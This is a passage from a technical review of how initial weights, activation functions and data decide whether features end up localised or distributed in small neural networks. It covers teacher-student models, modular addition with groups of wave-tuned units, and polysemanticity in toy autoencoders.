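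This would be the duplicated pattern described in the first section, which Zhang and colleagues say training does not reach. Whether a sigmoid network settles near such a saddle depends on how quickly the remaining differences between units grow. If the target averages zero, the constant term is uncorrelated with it, and the linear term dominates instead.

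## Teacher–student networks: how initial weights can override the activation function

In most tasks nobody knows in advance which features a network should learn, so it is hard to tell which unit has learned which feature. Teacher–student experiments avoid this problem. A small network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another network, the student, trains on those labels. The teacher's units serve as the known features, so researchers can compare every student unit with every teacher unit.

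Let $w_i$ be the incoming weights of student unit $i$, $w^*_n$ those of teacher unit $n$, and $N$ the number of inputs. Two tables of overlaps summarise the comparison:

$$Q_{ik}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{N},\qquad R_{in}=\frac{w_i\cdot w^*_n}{N}.$$

The diagonal entries of $Q$ give the size of each student unit, and the other entries measure how similar the student units are. If the teacher's units point in perpendicular directions, $R$ is the table of strengths from the first section, so each column shows how a feature is spread across the student units, and each row shows how a student unit mixes features.

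### Three units that start out as one

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, followed these overlaps through training. Their student and teacher had three units each, an S-shaped activation function called erf, and outgoing weights fixed at one. The student soon reached a plateau on which each of its units overlapped equally with all three teacher units. With $K$ units in both networks, small learning rates give

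$$Q_{ii}=Q_{ik}=\frac1{2K-1},\qquad R_{in}=\frac1{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}},$$

or 0.2 and 0.26 for $K=3$. Two vectors whose overlap equals both their squared lengths are identical, so the student units are copies of one another. Every feature has a spread of three, and every unit a mixing of three.

This is the duplicated pattern, which never appeared during training in the simulations of Zhang and colleagues. The fixed outgoing weights probably explain the difference. They move all the student units in the same direction from the start, whereas small random outgoing weights differ in size and sign.

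The plateau is unstable. If a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by a small amount $r$ and its overlaps with the others fall by $r/(K-1)$, the difference grows exponentially. For $K=3$ it grows by a factor of $e$ in a time of about $22/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and time is the number of training examples divided by $N$. Saad and Solla started with overlaps below $10^{-12}$, so the difference takes roughly 26 such periods to become large. Each student unit then comes to match one teacher unit and loses its overlap with the rest. If the teacher units differ in importance, the student learns them one at a time, starting with the most important.

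In this experiment, the initial weights determine which student unit copies which teacher unit and how long that takes. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) likewise finds a shorter plateau when the initial overlaps vary more. But the initial weights do not affect whether the features end up localised, because with equal numbers of units and outgoing weights fixed at one, the student can fit the teacher perfectly only by copying each teacher unit once. The result also limits the lowest-order rule from the previous section, since erf, like tanh, is linear near zero, and its features start out distributed but end up localised.

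### Sigmoidal students and ReLU students

A student with more units than its teacher has more ways to reproduce the teacher's output. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained five-unit students on a two-unit teacher, again with outgoing weights fixed at one. In the sigmoidal (erf) student, two units copied the two teacher units and the other three carried no information about the teacher. In the ReLU student, all five units overlapped with some teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues attribute this to how easily ReLU units can re-express a sum of other ReLU units. For example, proportional ReLU units add up exactly to a single ReLU unit, which is not true of erf units.

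The idle units are not harmless. If the teacher's labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the final error of a sigmoidal student with $K$ units and a teacher with $M$ units is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\Big(K-M+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Big)$$

at small learning rates. With five units and two teacher units, the three spare units cause 72 per cent of the error, because they pick up noise and contribute nothing useful.

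When Goldt and colleagues trained the outgoing weights as well, the sigmoidal student used all five of its units. Two copied one teacher unit and three copied the other, and the outgoing weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher's. The student averaged several noisy estimates of each teacher unit, so adding units now reduced the error. The 2021 study of over-realizable learning found a similar arrangement, with two student units for each teacher unit.

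This literature calls all these sigmoidal students "specialised", although they store their features differently. With fixed outgoing weights, each feature has a spread of about one. With trained outgoing weights, the spread is about two or three and only the mixing is one, as in arrangement B. A specialised unit is monosemantic, but its feature need not be localised.

When Goldt and colleagues compared sigmoidal and ReLU students, they changed the variance of the initial weights as well as the activation function. The variance was 1 for sigmoidal networks and $1/\sqrt N$ for ReLU networks, or 0.036 for $N = 784$ inputs. Their experiment therefore cannot show that the activation function alone caused the difference between the two kinds of student.

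Other work shows that ReLU units can specialise. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, studied large networks in which student and teacher have the same number of units. They found that ReLU students specialise continuously once the training set exceeds a critical size. With more than three sigmoidal units, the change is abrupt, and poor unspecialised states persist even with very large training sets. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) also finds a continuous transition. Both analyses use statistical physics to find the typical states for a training set of a given size, so they can't be used to predict which state gradient descent reaches from particular initial weights.

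### Changing the initial weights

In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis and colleagues chose initial weights that made a ReLU student specialise and kept a sigmoidal student from specialising, the reverse of what Goldt and colleagues had found.

One experiment tested which property of the weights mattered, using a teacher with one unit and a student with two. The student's initial outgoing weights were $(r\cos\theta,\,r\sin\theta)$, so one unit has all the outgoing weight at $\theta=0$ and the two units have equal amounts at $\theta=45^\circ$. With both activation functions, $\theta$ had the strongest effect on how evenly the student used its units after training, although the overall size of the weights in each layer also mattered.

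The experiments of Jarvis and colleagues support the claim that sufficiently unequal initial weights can override the activation function. This is weaker than their conclusion that the initial weights, rather than the activation function, are chiefly responsible for specialisation. At $\theta=0$, one unit starts with an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights receive no gradient at first and the other unit has a large head start. Goldt and colleagues excluded such differences in their main comparison by fixing every outgoing weight at one. Their experiments with both layers trained would also lead one to expect a sigmoidal student whose two units both copy the same teacher unit. The two sets of results are compatible if the activation function matters when the units start out alike but can be overridden when their initial weights are unequal enough.

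### A race between two units

Jarvis and colleagues explain the effect with a linear network that has two hidden units and one output. Each unit forms a pathway from input to output, and the two pathways compete to learn the same target. They assume that both units' incoming weights already point along the direction that predicts the target. Let $s$ be the correlation of that direction with the target, $d$ its variance, $h$ a unit's outgoing weight, and $w$ the length of its incoming weights. The pathway contributes $\omega=hw$, and on its own it follows

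$$\dot h=w\,(s-\omega d),\qquad \dot w=h\,(s-\omega d).$$

By the conservation law for linear networks given earlier, the imbalance

$$\lambda=h^2-w^2,$$

keeps its initial value. (Jarvis and colleagues write it as $h^2-ww^\top$, with $w$ the whole vector of incoming weights.) The product rule gives $\dot\omega=(h^2+w^2)(s-\omega d)$, and since $(h^2+w^2)^2=\lambda^2+4\omega^2$,

$$\dot\omega=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4\omega^2}\;(s-\omega d).$$

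For a balanced pathway the square root is $2\omega$, which is tiny at the start, so learning begins slowly. For an imbalanced pathway it is at least $|\lambda|$ from the first step. Near the end of training, $\omega$ is close to $s/d$ and the remaining error shrinks at the rate

$$k=\sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2d^2}.$$

The full solution for $\omega(t)$ depends on time only through $e^{kt}$.

Jarvis and colleagues define a pathway's *escaping time* as the time when $\omega$ reaches a small threshold, and its *hitting time* as the time when $\omega$ comes within a small distance of its final value. The network specialises if one pathway's hitting time comes before the other's escaping time. The table below applies their formulas to single pathways with $s=d=1$, incoming weights of length 0.01, and the threshold and distance both set to 0.05.

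| Imbalance $\lambda$ | Initial outgoing weight | $k$ | Escaping time | Hitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 3.13 | 6.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.04 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 5.39 | 0.006 | 0.57 |

$k$ mainly describes the end of training, although Jarvis and colleagues present it as the quantity that sets the speed of learning. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increases $k$ by only 12 per cent but cuts the escaping time by a factor of more than 70, so most of the advantage comes from shortening the slow start.

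When a pathway with $\lambda=5$ competes with a balanced one, the $\lambda=5$ pathway finishes learning at time 0.57 approximately, long before the balanced pathway would have escaped at 3.13. The balanced pathway also falls further behind because the faster one removes the error that both learn from. A pathway with $\lambda=1$ escapes at 0.04, before the $\lambda=5$ pathway can finish, so both learn part of the target.

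Jarvis and colleagues mapped the outcomes in a phase diagram whose axes are the imbalances of the slower and faster pathways. The colour shows how close the slower pathway ever comes to escaping. Increasing the faster pathway's imbalance moves the network from shared to specialised solutions, and increasing the slower pathway's imbalance counteracts this. The diagram covers only pathways whose outgoing weights are larger than their incoming weights, because earlier work links the opposite case to "lazy" training, in which features hardly change.

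They had to compute the slower pathway's course numerically, but each pathway's final share of the learned mapping follows from the equations. Both pathways respond to the same remaining error, so $h+w$ grows by the same factor in each, and $h-w$ shrinks by that factor. Training ends when the two contributions add up to $s/d$. The slower pathway's share is about 0.015 per cent with imbalances of 5 and 0, and 17 per cent with imbalances of 5 and 1.

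### What the race means for the linear–quadratic split

The data cannot separate the timescales in a linear network with one output. Such a network has only one nonzero singular value, so there is only one direction to learn (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2024, *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*). Zhang and colleagues treat it as a special case because a single unit can compute the target, so training passes no intermediate saddle. The two units can still take very different times to grow, and one can end up with the whole feature.

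This is consistent with the earlier result that all linear units grow at the same rate along a given direction, because the sum $h+w$ grows at the same rate in both pathways. But the sum starts at 2.25 in the pathway with $\lambda=5$ and at 0.02 in the balanced one, and training preserves this ratio of 112 to 1. If both sums came from the same Gaussian distribution, they would differ by at least this much in only about one draw in 90. In a layer of 50 units, one unit would practically never start that far ahead of all the others.

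Linear layers preserve the initial differences between units and quadratic layers enlarge them, but in both cases the result depends on how large those differences are at the start. Linear units that start sufficiently unequal produce a localised feature, while quadratic units that start with identical weights never separate. Zhang and colleagues derived their split between linear and quadratic networks for small, independent Gaussian initial weights of the same typical size in every unit, so the split depends on that condition as well as on the architecture.

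For the same reason, imbalance between units must be distinguished from imbalance between layers. If all the outgoing weights of a linear layer are drawn from a Gaussian with ten times the standard deviation of the incoming weights, every unit is imbalanced but none stands out. The units' shares in the learned direction are still Gaussian and the expected spread is still about $H/3$, so the race alone gives no reason to expect localised features.

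### Two tests on autoencoders

Jarvis and colleagues looked for the effect of imbalance in larger networks, but they changed the scale of whole layers. They trained a variational autoencoder on computer-generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes. This network compresses each picture into a few numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the picture from them. A few known factors determine each picture. They changed the initial weights in the part of the network that computes the latents, multiplying the usual values by a gain $g$ in the earlier layers and by $1/g$ in the last layer. They tried gains between 0.3 and 3, with four runs for each.

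Smaller gains gave higher disentanglement scores, while the quality of the reconstructions hardly changed. Jarvis and colleagues show a latent that controls a single factor at a gain of 0.3, and one that mixes several at a gain of 2. The disentanglement score measures how much latents mix factors, and is highest when each latent predicts only one. The result therefore suggests that initial weights can influence how monosemantic the latents are, but it provides little evidence about whether a factor occupies one latent or many. They call the evidence preliminary.

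The other test used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity using many more units, only a few of which should be active at once. It had 2,048 ReLU units and took as input the 16 latents of a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. Training normally includes a penalty on activity to keep most units silent. Without this penalty, units responded to fewer of the 60,000 images when the initial outgoing weights were large and the incoming weights small. The initial weights made no difference when the penalty was included.

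This shows that an imbalance between layers can make units respond more rarely, but not that it localises features. A hundred units that respond to the same few images would count as very sparse, although the feature they share would have a spread of 100. Units that never respond also increase measured sparsity. The imbalance had no effect under the penalty, which suggests that explicitly penalising activity can outweigh the initial weights.

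### Forgetting an earlier task

Where a feature is stored can matter even if it does not affect the error. Jarvis and colleagues trained a two-unit student on one teacher and then on another, with a separate set of outgoing weights for each task, and measured how much of the first task it forgot.

A student that had specialised still had a free unit when the new task arrived. It forgot the first task most when the two tasks were moderately similar. For very similar tasks, reusing the occupied unit does little harm, and for very different ones the student uses the free unit and leaves the occupied one alone. For moderately similar tasks, it reuses the occupied unit and changes it enough to damage the first task. Earlier work named this pattern Maslow's hammer. If both units had learned the first task, the student had no free unit, and the less similar the tasks were, the more it forgot.

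The initial weights for the new task also mattered. When Jarvis and colleagues gave a specialised student large and unequal outgoing weights for the second task, it reused the occupied unit even for very different tasks, and Maslow's hammer disappeared. They found similar curves in a larger sigmoidal network that learned to classify five handwritten digits and then another five, with zero to five digits in common. They describe these results as mainly qualitative.

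Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting, also worked only when the student had specialised. The method estimates how important each weight was for the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. In a specialised student, it protected the unit used for the old task and left the other free to learn, and penalty strengths of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ gave low errors on both tasks. In an unspecialised student, both units were equally important, so a strong penalty prevented the student from learning the new task and a weak one let it forget the old one.

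### How long initial differences last

The race assumes gradient flow, whereas ordinary training uses finite steps and small batches, often with weight decay or Adam. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of these differences in a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose prediction is $abx$. Gradient flow conserves $a^2-b^2$, the same imbalance as in the race. Weight decay of strength $\mu$ shrinks it as $e^{-2\mu t}$, where $t$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, SGD reduces the imbalance at a rate of order $\eta^2/B$ per step, while Adam reduces it at a rate of order $\eta$ per step. Adam therefore removes the imbalance much faster than SGD at small learning rates.

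They then trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, varying the size of the initial weights. The table shows the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst initial sizes, for batches of 128 images.

| Training | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs | about 26 |
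| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.001 | 17.4 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.005 | below 1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |
| Well-tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation | 0.0 |

In the first row, the networks reached at least 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training images whatever the initial size of their weights, so fitting the data had not erased the effect of the initial weights. The two rows with weight decay agree with the simple model, in which the weaker decay leaves about 15 per cent of the initial imbalance and the stronger decay leaves less than 0.01 per cent. Das and colleagues caution that such formulas are a guide for deep networks and have not been proved for them.

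These experiments measure how the overall size of the initial weights affects accuracy, not where the features are stored. The linear race shows that training can erase the first effect while preserving the second. Each step of SGD, including its noise and any weight decay, applies the same linear transformation to the weights of every linear unit. Weight decay therefore drives the imbalance of both pathways to zero without equalising their shares of the mapping. If one pathway starts with $\lambda=5$ and the other is balanced, the first still has more than 99.9 per cent of the mapping after its imbalance has disappeared.

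Adam could undo an initial advantage that SGD preserves. In the simplified version of Adam discussed earlier, which moves all weights at the same speed, the slower pathway in this example would end up with about 12 per cent of the mapping instead of 0.015 per cent. The two units' incoming weight vectors would have equal length, giving the feature a spread of two. Initial weights can still matter under Adam, however. When Jarvis and colleagues trained their variational autoencoder with it, the disentanglement score still depended on the initial gain.

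## Modular addition: features held by groups of units

In the networks discussed so far, a single unit could hold a whole feature, even where training spread it over many. In modular addition, each feature needs more than one unit. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to output the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. With $p=12$ this is clock arithmetic, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

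Trained networks usually solve modular addition with waves. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU units on all pairs of numbers for $p=23$. Each unit had one incoming weight per number and one outgoing weight per possible answer. After training, each set of weights traced a cosine wave when plotted against the corresponding numbers or answers. Each unit's two waves had the same frequency, and together the units used all 11 available frequencies.

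A wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ cycles as the number runs from 0 to $p-1$, so it wraps around just as addition modulo $p$ does. With $\omega=2\pi k/p$, a network can score each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is highest at the correct remainder. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. For $p=23$ and $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.96. But the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ between frequencies, and when the scores from all 11 frequencies are added, the correct answer gets 11 and every other answer gets $-\tfrac12$. Each frequency counts as one feature below.

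### Why one frequency needs several units

A unit's contribution to the scores is its outgoing wave multiplied by a number that depends on $a$ and $b$. That number can rescale or flip the wave, but it cannot shift the wave so that its peak follows $a+b$. A single unit therefore cannot compute the score for even one frequency, whatever its activation function.

Several units can do it together. Suppose the units square their input, and write $A=\omega a+\varphi$, $B=\omega b+\varphi$ and $C=\omega c+2\varphi$ for some phase $\varphi$, which shifts the waves sideways. Two units with opposite outgoing weights produce

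$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2\cos C-(\cos A-\cos B)^2\cos C=4\cos A\cos B\cos C .$$

The product on the right is a sum of four waves:

$$\cos(A+B-C)+\cos(A+B+C)+\cos(A-B+C)+\cos(A-B-C).$$

The phase drops out of the first wave, which leaves the desired $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. The other three waves shift by $4\varphi$, $2\varphi$ and $-2\varphi$. If three such pairs of units have phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the unwanted waves cancel and $3\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ remains. Six units are therefore enough for one frequency. Three squaring units tuned to that frequency are too few, because $\cos(\omega(a+b))$ is a quadratic expression of rank four in the sines and cosines of $\omega a$ and $\omega b$, so it requires at least four squares, and each unit supplies only one.

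The size of the group depends on the architecture as well as the task. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that for a sum of $n$ numbers, $(n+1)\,2^{n-1}$ units per frequency suffice if each unit raises its input to the $n$-th power. That is 6 units for two numbers, 16 for three and 40 for four. In 2,205 training runs, the width networks needed for a near-perfect fit grew in line with this formula. A recurrent network can avoid this growth by using the same units to add one number at a time. Marchetti and colleagues construct the recurrent network's weights by hand and have only partial evidence that training finds them.

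He and colleagues tested whether the units need different phases by building networks of 128 units directly from waves. With all frequencies and with phases spread around the full circle, the loss was about $7\times10^{-15}$. When they confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82, worse than the 3.14 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

The same cancellation explains how ReLU units can act as squaring units. ReLU is half the sum of $x$ and $|x|$, and the linear terms cancel across a group of units with evenly spread phases, which leaves the $|x|$ terms. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with $|x|$ or $x^2$, every answer stayed correct, but with $x$ or $x^3$ the accuracy fell to about 4 per cent. In their networks, $a$ and $b$ share the same incoming weights, so the units cannot form $\cos A-\cos B$. As a result,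 the answers $2a$ and $2b$ each get a false peak half as high as the true one, which does no harm once the weights are large enough.

### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin and colleagues' alternating gradient flows, the source of the earlier law for a single unit's growth, also describe how such a group forms. They model training as a cycle of two phases.

At the start, all units are *dormant*, meaning too small to affect the output. The remaining error is then constant, and each dormant unit turns, independently of the others, towards a direction of higher utility $\mathcal U_i$ (the correlation of its output with that error). A squaring unit with initial weights of size $\|\theta_i(0)\|$ reaches size one when its accumulated utility satisfies

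$$3\int_0^t \mathcal U_i\,ds=\frac{1}{\|\theta_i(0)\|}-1 .$$

The first unit to reach its threshold becomes *active*. This starts the second phase of the cycle, in which all active units adjust together until the loss stops falling. An active unit can shrink back to dormancy during this phase. The remaining error then defines a new utility, and the dormant units resume from the sizes and directions they had already reached. The loss plateaus during the dormant phase and drops suddenly during the adjustment.

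Kunin and colleagues prove that this cycle matches gradient flow in the limit of vanishing initial weights, but only for diagonal linear networks. For other architectures, they compare it with simulations. In ordinary linear networks, the hidden units can be rotated freely, so Kunin and colleagues replace them with perpendicular directions that become active one at a time. Within this single framework, directions become active in linear networks and units become active in quadratic ones, the same division that Zhang and colleagues draw.

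### The data set the order

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encode each number by cyclically shifting a fixed list of $p$ values, called the template. The usual one-hot code is a special case, and other templates contain some frequencies more strongly than others. If $m_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in the template, a dormant unit aligned with that frequency has a utility proportional to $m_k^3$, so strong frequencies have a large advantage.

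The trained network had 18 squaring units, with $p=20$ and a template made of three waves. The growth speeds below are for aligned units of equal size. The loss levels follow from the paper's formula, which gives an initial loss of 6.56.

| Frequency | Strength in the template | Relative growth speed | Predicted loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

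The network learned the frequencies in this order. When Kunin and colleagues ran alternating gradient flows numerically from the same initial weights, the predicted growth of each frequency closely matched the simulated training. By the end of training, the units had formed groups that each shared a frequency, with varied phases within each group.

Their mathematical analysis simplifies the step that matters most for the size of the groups by assuming that a whole group of aligned units becomes active at once, although the cycle activates one unit at a time. The assumption is reasonable in one respect. By the formulas above, a single unit can remove at most a ninth of the error at its frequency, and two units 90 degrees apart in phase can remove a third, so most of the error remains after the first unit becomes active and continues to attract other units. But if the initial weights were vanishingly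 small, those units would become active one after another, and each large drop in the loss should break up into smaller ones.

Their claim that the utility has no local maxima except at the strongest frequency also seems too strong. It would mean that every dormant unit learns that frequency first. But if a unit holds only a weaker frequency, shifting a small amount $\delta$ of its weights to a stronger one lowers utility by order $\delta^2$ and raises it by only order $\delta^3$. Each frequency is therefore a local maximum, and a unit's initial weights can tie it to a weak one. The order of learning stays the same, because units tied to weak frequencies also grow more slowly.

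### The race between frequencies inside a unit

With one-hot inputs, all frequencies are equally strong and the data no longer favour any of them. A unit's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and only one usually survives. He and colleagues explain which one. For each frequency in a unit, let $\alpha$ be the amplitude of the incoming wave, $\beta$ that of the outgoing wave, and $D$ the misalignment, which is twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. While the weights are small, these follow

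$$\dot\alpha=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D=-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D .$$

No other frequency appears in these equations, so each frequency in a unit grows independently of the others. The self-reinforcing growth that earlier separated units from one another now separates the frequencies within a single unit.

He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. In their simulations with random amplitudes, the winner typically had a fairly large initial amplitude and a small misalignment. Integrating the equations shows how initial amplitude and misalignment trade off. The table gives the time, in units of $1/(p\kappa)$, that a frequency needs to grow large if both its amplitudes start at $\kappa$.

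| Initial misalignment | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to grow large | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

Since the time is inversely proportional to $\kappa$, an amplitude advantage of about 21 per cent makes up for a 90-degree misalignment. Phase differences below 45 degrees hardly matter unless the amplitudes are nearly equal. The waves also line up early. He et al. derive a conservation law which implies that a 90-degree misalignment falls to about 4 degrees by the time the outgoing amplitude doubles.

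Under the equations, the losing frequencies fall behind but don't disappear, though weight decay can remove them. He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the number pairs with strong weight decay. The network first memorised these pairs, with one main frequency in each unit and traces of others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose late in training, a delay known as grokking, as weight decay removed the traces.

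In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for squaring units whose weight vectors keep a fixed length. Each unit converges to a single frequency with probability one. The proof uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the outputs are small. Over random initial weights, a unit is equally likely to converge to any of the frequencies, and the phases are spread evenly around the circle. The random initial weights therefore produce the varied phases that the cancellation requires.

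The theorem does not carry over to every ReLU unit. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) trains one ReLU unit alone and finds starting points from which the unit never settles on a frequency. In the simplest case, only one pair of numbers activates the unit at first. Training then silences the unit, and its weights stop changing while spread equally over all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. Such starting points have positive probability, but for $p=23$ and Gaussian weights they make up fewer than one in 300,000. In another case, the unit remains active and memorises a single pair.

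### Two timescales in one network

When the template favours some frequencies, the data and the initial weights both affect how long a plateau lasts. In Kunin and colleagues' estimate, the wait for the next frequency is at least proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\mu\,m_k^3},$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the largest dormant unit when the wait begins. The factor $m_k^3$ comes from the data and favours the same frequency in every unit. The factor $\mu$ goes back to the initial weights and favours particular units.

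How much the initial weights matter depends on the template. If one frequency is twice as strong as another, it grows eight times as fast, and a unit would need an initial amplitude about eight times larger at the weaker frequency to settle on it. If the strengths differ by only 10 per cent, the speeds differ by a third. The initial amplitudes vary by about that much between Gaussian units, so the initial weights can often reverse the preference. With one-hot inputs, the initial weights determine both which frequency each unit learns and which units grow first.

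Tasks other than addition show that the order in which a network learns features and the number of units that hold each one can follow different rules. In some mathematical groups, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube, the order of operations matters, and matrices take the place of waves. Marchetti and colleagues predict that networks with vanishingly small initial weights and one-hot inputs learn the features with smaller matrices first, though the effect is slight for two inputs. In the simulations in He and colleagues' paper on group composition, more units settled on features with larger matrices. Larger matrices have more entries, so these features make up more of the random initial weights. The two results are compatible because the first concerns when a feature appears and the second concerns how many units end up with it.

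### Spread and mixing of a frequency

The network with 512 ReLU units has about 47 units for each of its 11 frequencies. He and colleagues found that the waves had nearly the same amplitude in all units, so each frequency should have a spread close to 47. The mixing in a unit should be close to one. ReLU units also pick up traces of multiples of their main frequency, but the push towards the third multiple is only about a ninth as strong as the push towards the main frequency, and the push towards the fifth is about a twenty-fifth as strong. Traces of that size would raise the mixing to about 1.03.

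This is arrangement B from the first section, with distributed features and monosemantic units. The groups share no units, so the directions of different frequencies do not overlap and there is no superposition. The numbers change somewhat if the sine and cosine parts of each frequency count as separate features. Evenly spread phases then give a spread of about 31 and an average mixing of 1.4.

Squaring units should produce smaller groups, because units that start ahead outgrow the others. He and colleagues saw signs of this in a network with one-hot inputs and squaring units, where a few units with well-aligned phases grew to dominate the output and made training unstable. Their ReLU network had no such imbalance, but they trained it with AdamW, which tends to even out the growth of units regardless of the activation function.

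This separation between units cannot localise a frequency in a single squaring unit, however far it goes, because the network needs at least four such units to compute the frequency's score. Modular addition is an exception to Zhang and colleagues' remark linking silent units to localised features. Nearly all the units in a wide quadratic layer could stay silent while every feature remained distributed over a small group. The silent units could still be pruned without affecting the network's performance, but deleting any member of a minimal group would spoil the cancellation for its whole frequency.

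How small the groups become in practice is uncertain. Kunin and colleagues' network had 18 units for three frequencies, which is exactly six each if they divided evenly, so it had no spare units. If instead 66 units were each assigned independently and at random to one of 11 frequencies, a given frequency would get fewer than six units 44 per cent of the time. Networks close to the minimum width therefore rely on the remaining error to draw dormant units towards the frequencies that still lack them, while a layer of 512 has enough units for random assignment to work.

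## Toy autoencoders: polysemantic units and superposition

In the modular addition networks, many units share each feature, but each unit carries only one. In other networks, a feature can sit in a single unit that also carries an unrelated feature. Two kinds of small autoencoder show how this happens. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from the values of a hidden layer. In the first kind, the hidden layer has enough units for every feature to have its own, but some units end up with two. In the second, the hidden layer has fewer dimensions than there are features, so it can store them all only in overlapping directions.

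### Two features on one unit by chance

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, trained an autoencoder with $n$ features and $m\ge n$ hidden units. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Unit $k$ carries feature $i$ with strength $w_{ik}$, and the vector $w_i$ collects these strengths across all $m$ units. The network uses the same weights to encode and decode, so when feature $i$ is present, the output for feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)$. The reconstruction is perfect if every $w_i$ has length one and no two have a positive dot product.

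Giving each feature its own unit meets both conditions. Putting two features on the same unit with opposite signs, as in arrangement D of the first section, also meets them, because the ReLU removes the negative output. Both solutions have the same squared error.

The loss also contains an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute values of the hidden units and so favours inputs that activate few of them:

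$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2+\lambda\sum_k|w_{ik}|\Big].$$

Up to constant factors, gradient flow gives

$$\dot w_i=(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,w_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,w_j-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

The first term brings each vector to length one, the second pushes apart vectors that overlap positively, and the third shrinks every weight at the same speed. With at least as many units as features, the second term is weak early in training. Without it, the size of each nonzero weight follows

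$$\frac{d|w_{ik}|}{dt}=g_i\,|w_{ik}|-\lambda,\qquad g_i=1-\|w_i\|^2 .$$

Weights above the threshold $\lambda/g_i$ grow, and weights below it shrink to zero. The difference between two weights of the same feature grows at the rate $g_i$, so the largest weight stays the largest. As the small weights disappear, $g_i$ falls and the threshold rises, until only the weight that started largest is left and its unit alone represents the feature.

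This winner-take-all process differs from the one in quadratic networks, where one unit grows from near zero while the others lag behind. Here, the features become localised because the penalty subtracts the same amount from strong and weak weights. Without the penalty, all the weights of a feature would grow by the same factor, as in a linear network, and no unit would pull ahead. The initial weights have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt m$, so each $w_i$ starts with a length of order one rather than near zero.

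The process is slow when the penalty is weak. Lecomte and colleagues derive that the number of units carrying a feature falls roughly as $1/(\lambda t)^2$. With 100,000 units, $\lambda=10^{-5}$ and the unknown constants set to one, a feature would occupy 10,000 units at time 1,000, then 100 at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), a later workshop paper on the same mechanism, proposes noise in the hidden units as a second possible cause. The kind of noise matters, because independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every unit has the same distribution after any rotation of the hidden layer, so in this autoencoder it could not favour single units over other directions.

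### Counting the collisions

Each feature settles on its unit almost independently of the others, and two features can settle on the same one. All units are equally likely to start with the largest weight, so the probability that features $i$ and $j$ have the same top unit is $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, which gives an expected number of colliding pairs of

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac1m=\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

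In half of these pairs the two weights have the same sign. The vectors then overlap positively, and the second term of the flow drives at least one of the features off the unit. In the other half the signs differ, the ReLU hides the overlap, and nothing separates the pair. About $n^2/(4m)$ units should therefore end up polysemantic. For the 256 features that Lecomte and colleagues used, the formulas give:

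| Hidden units | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected colliding pairs | 127.5 | 63.8 | 31.9 | 8.0 |
| Expected polysemantic units | 64 | 32 | 16 | 4 |

In trained networks with 256 to 4,096 units, the number of polysemantic units was proportional to $n^2/m$, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate.

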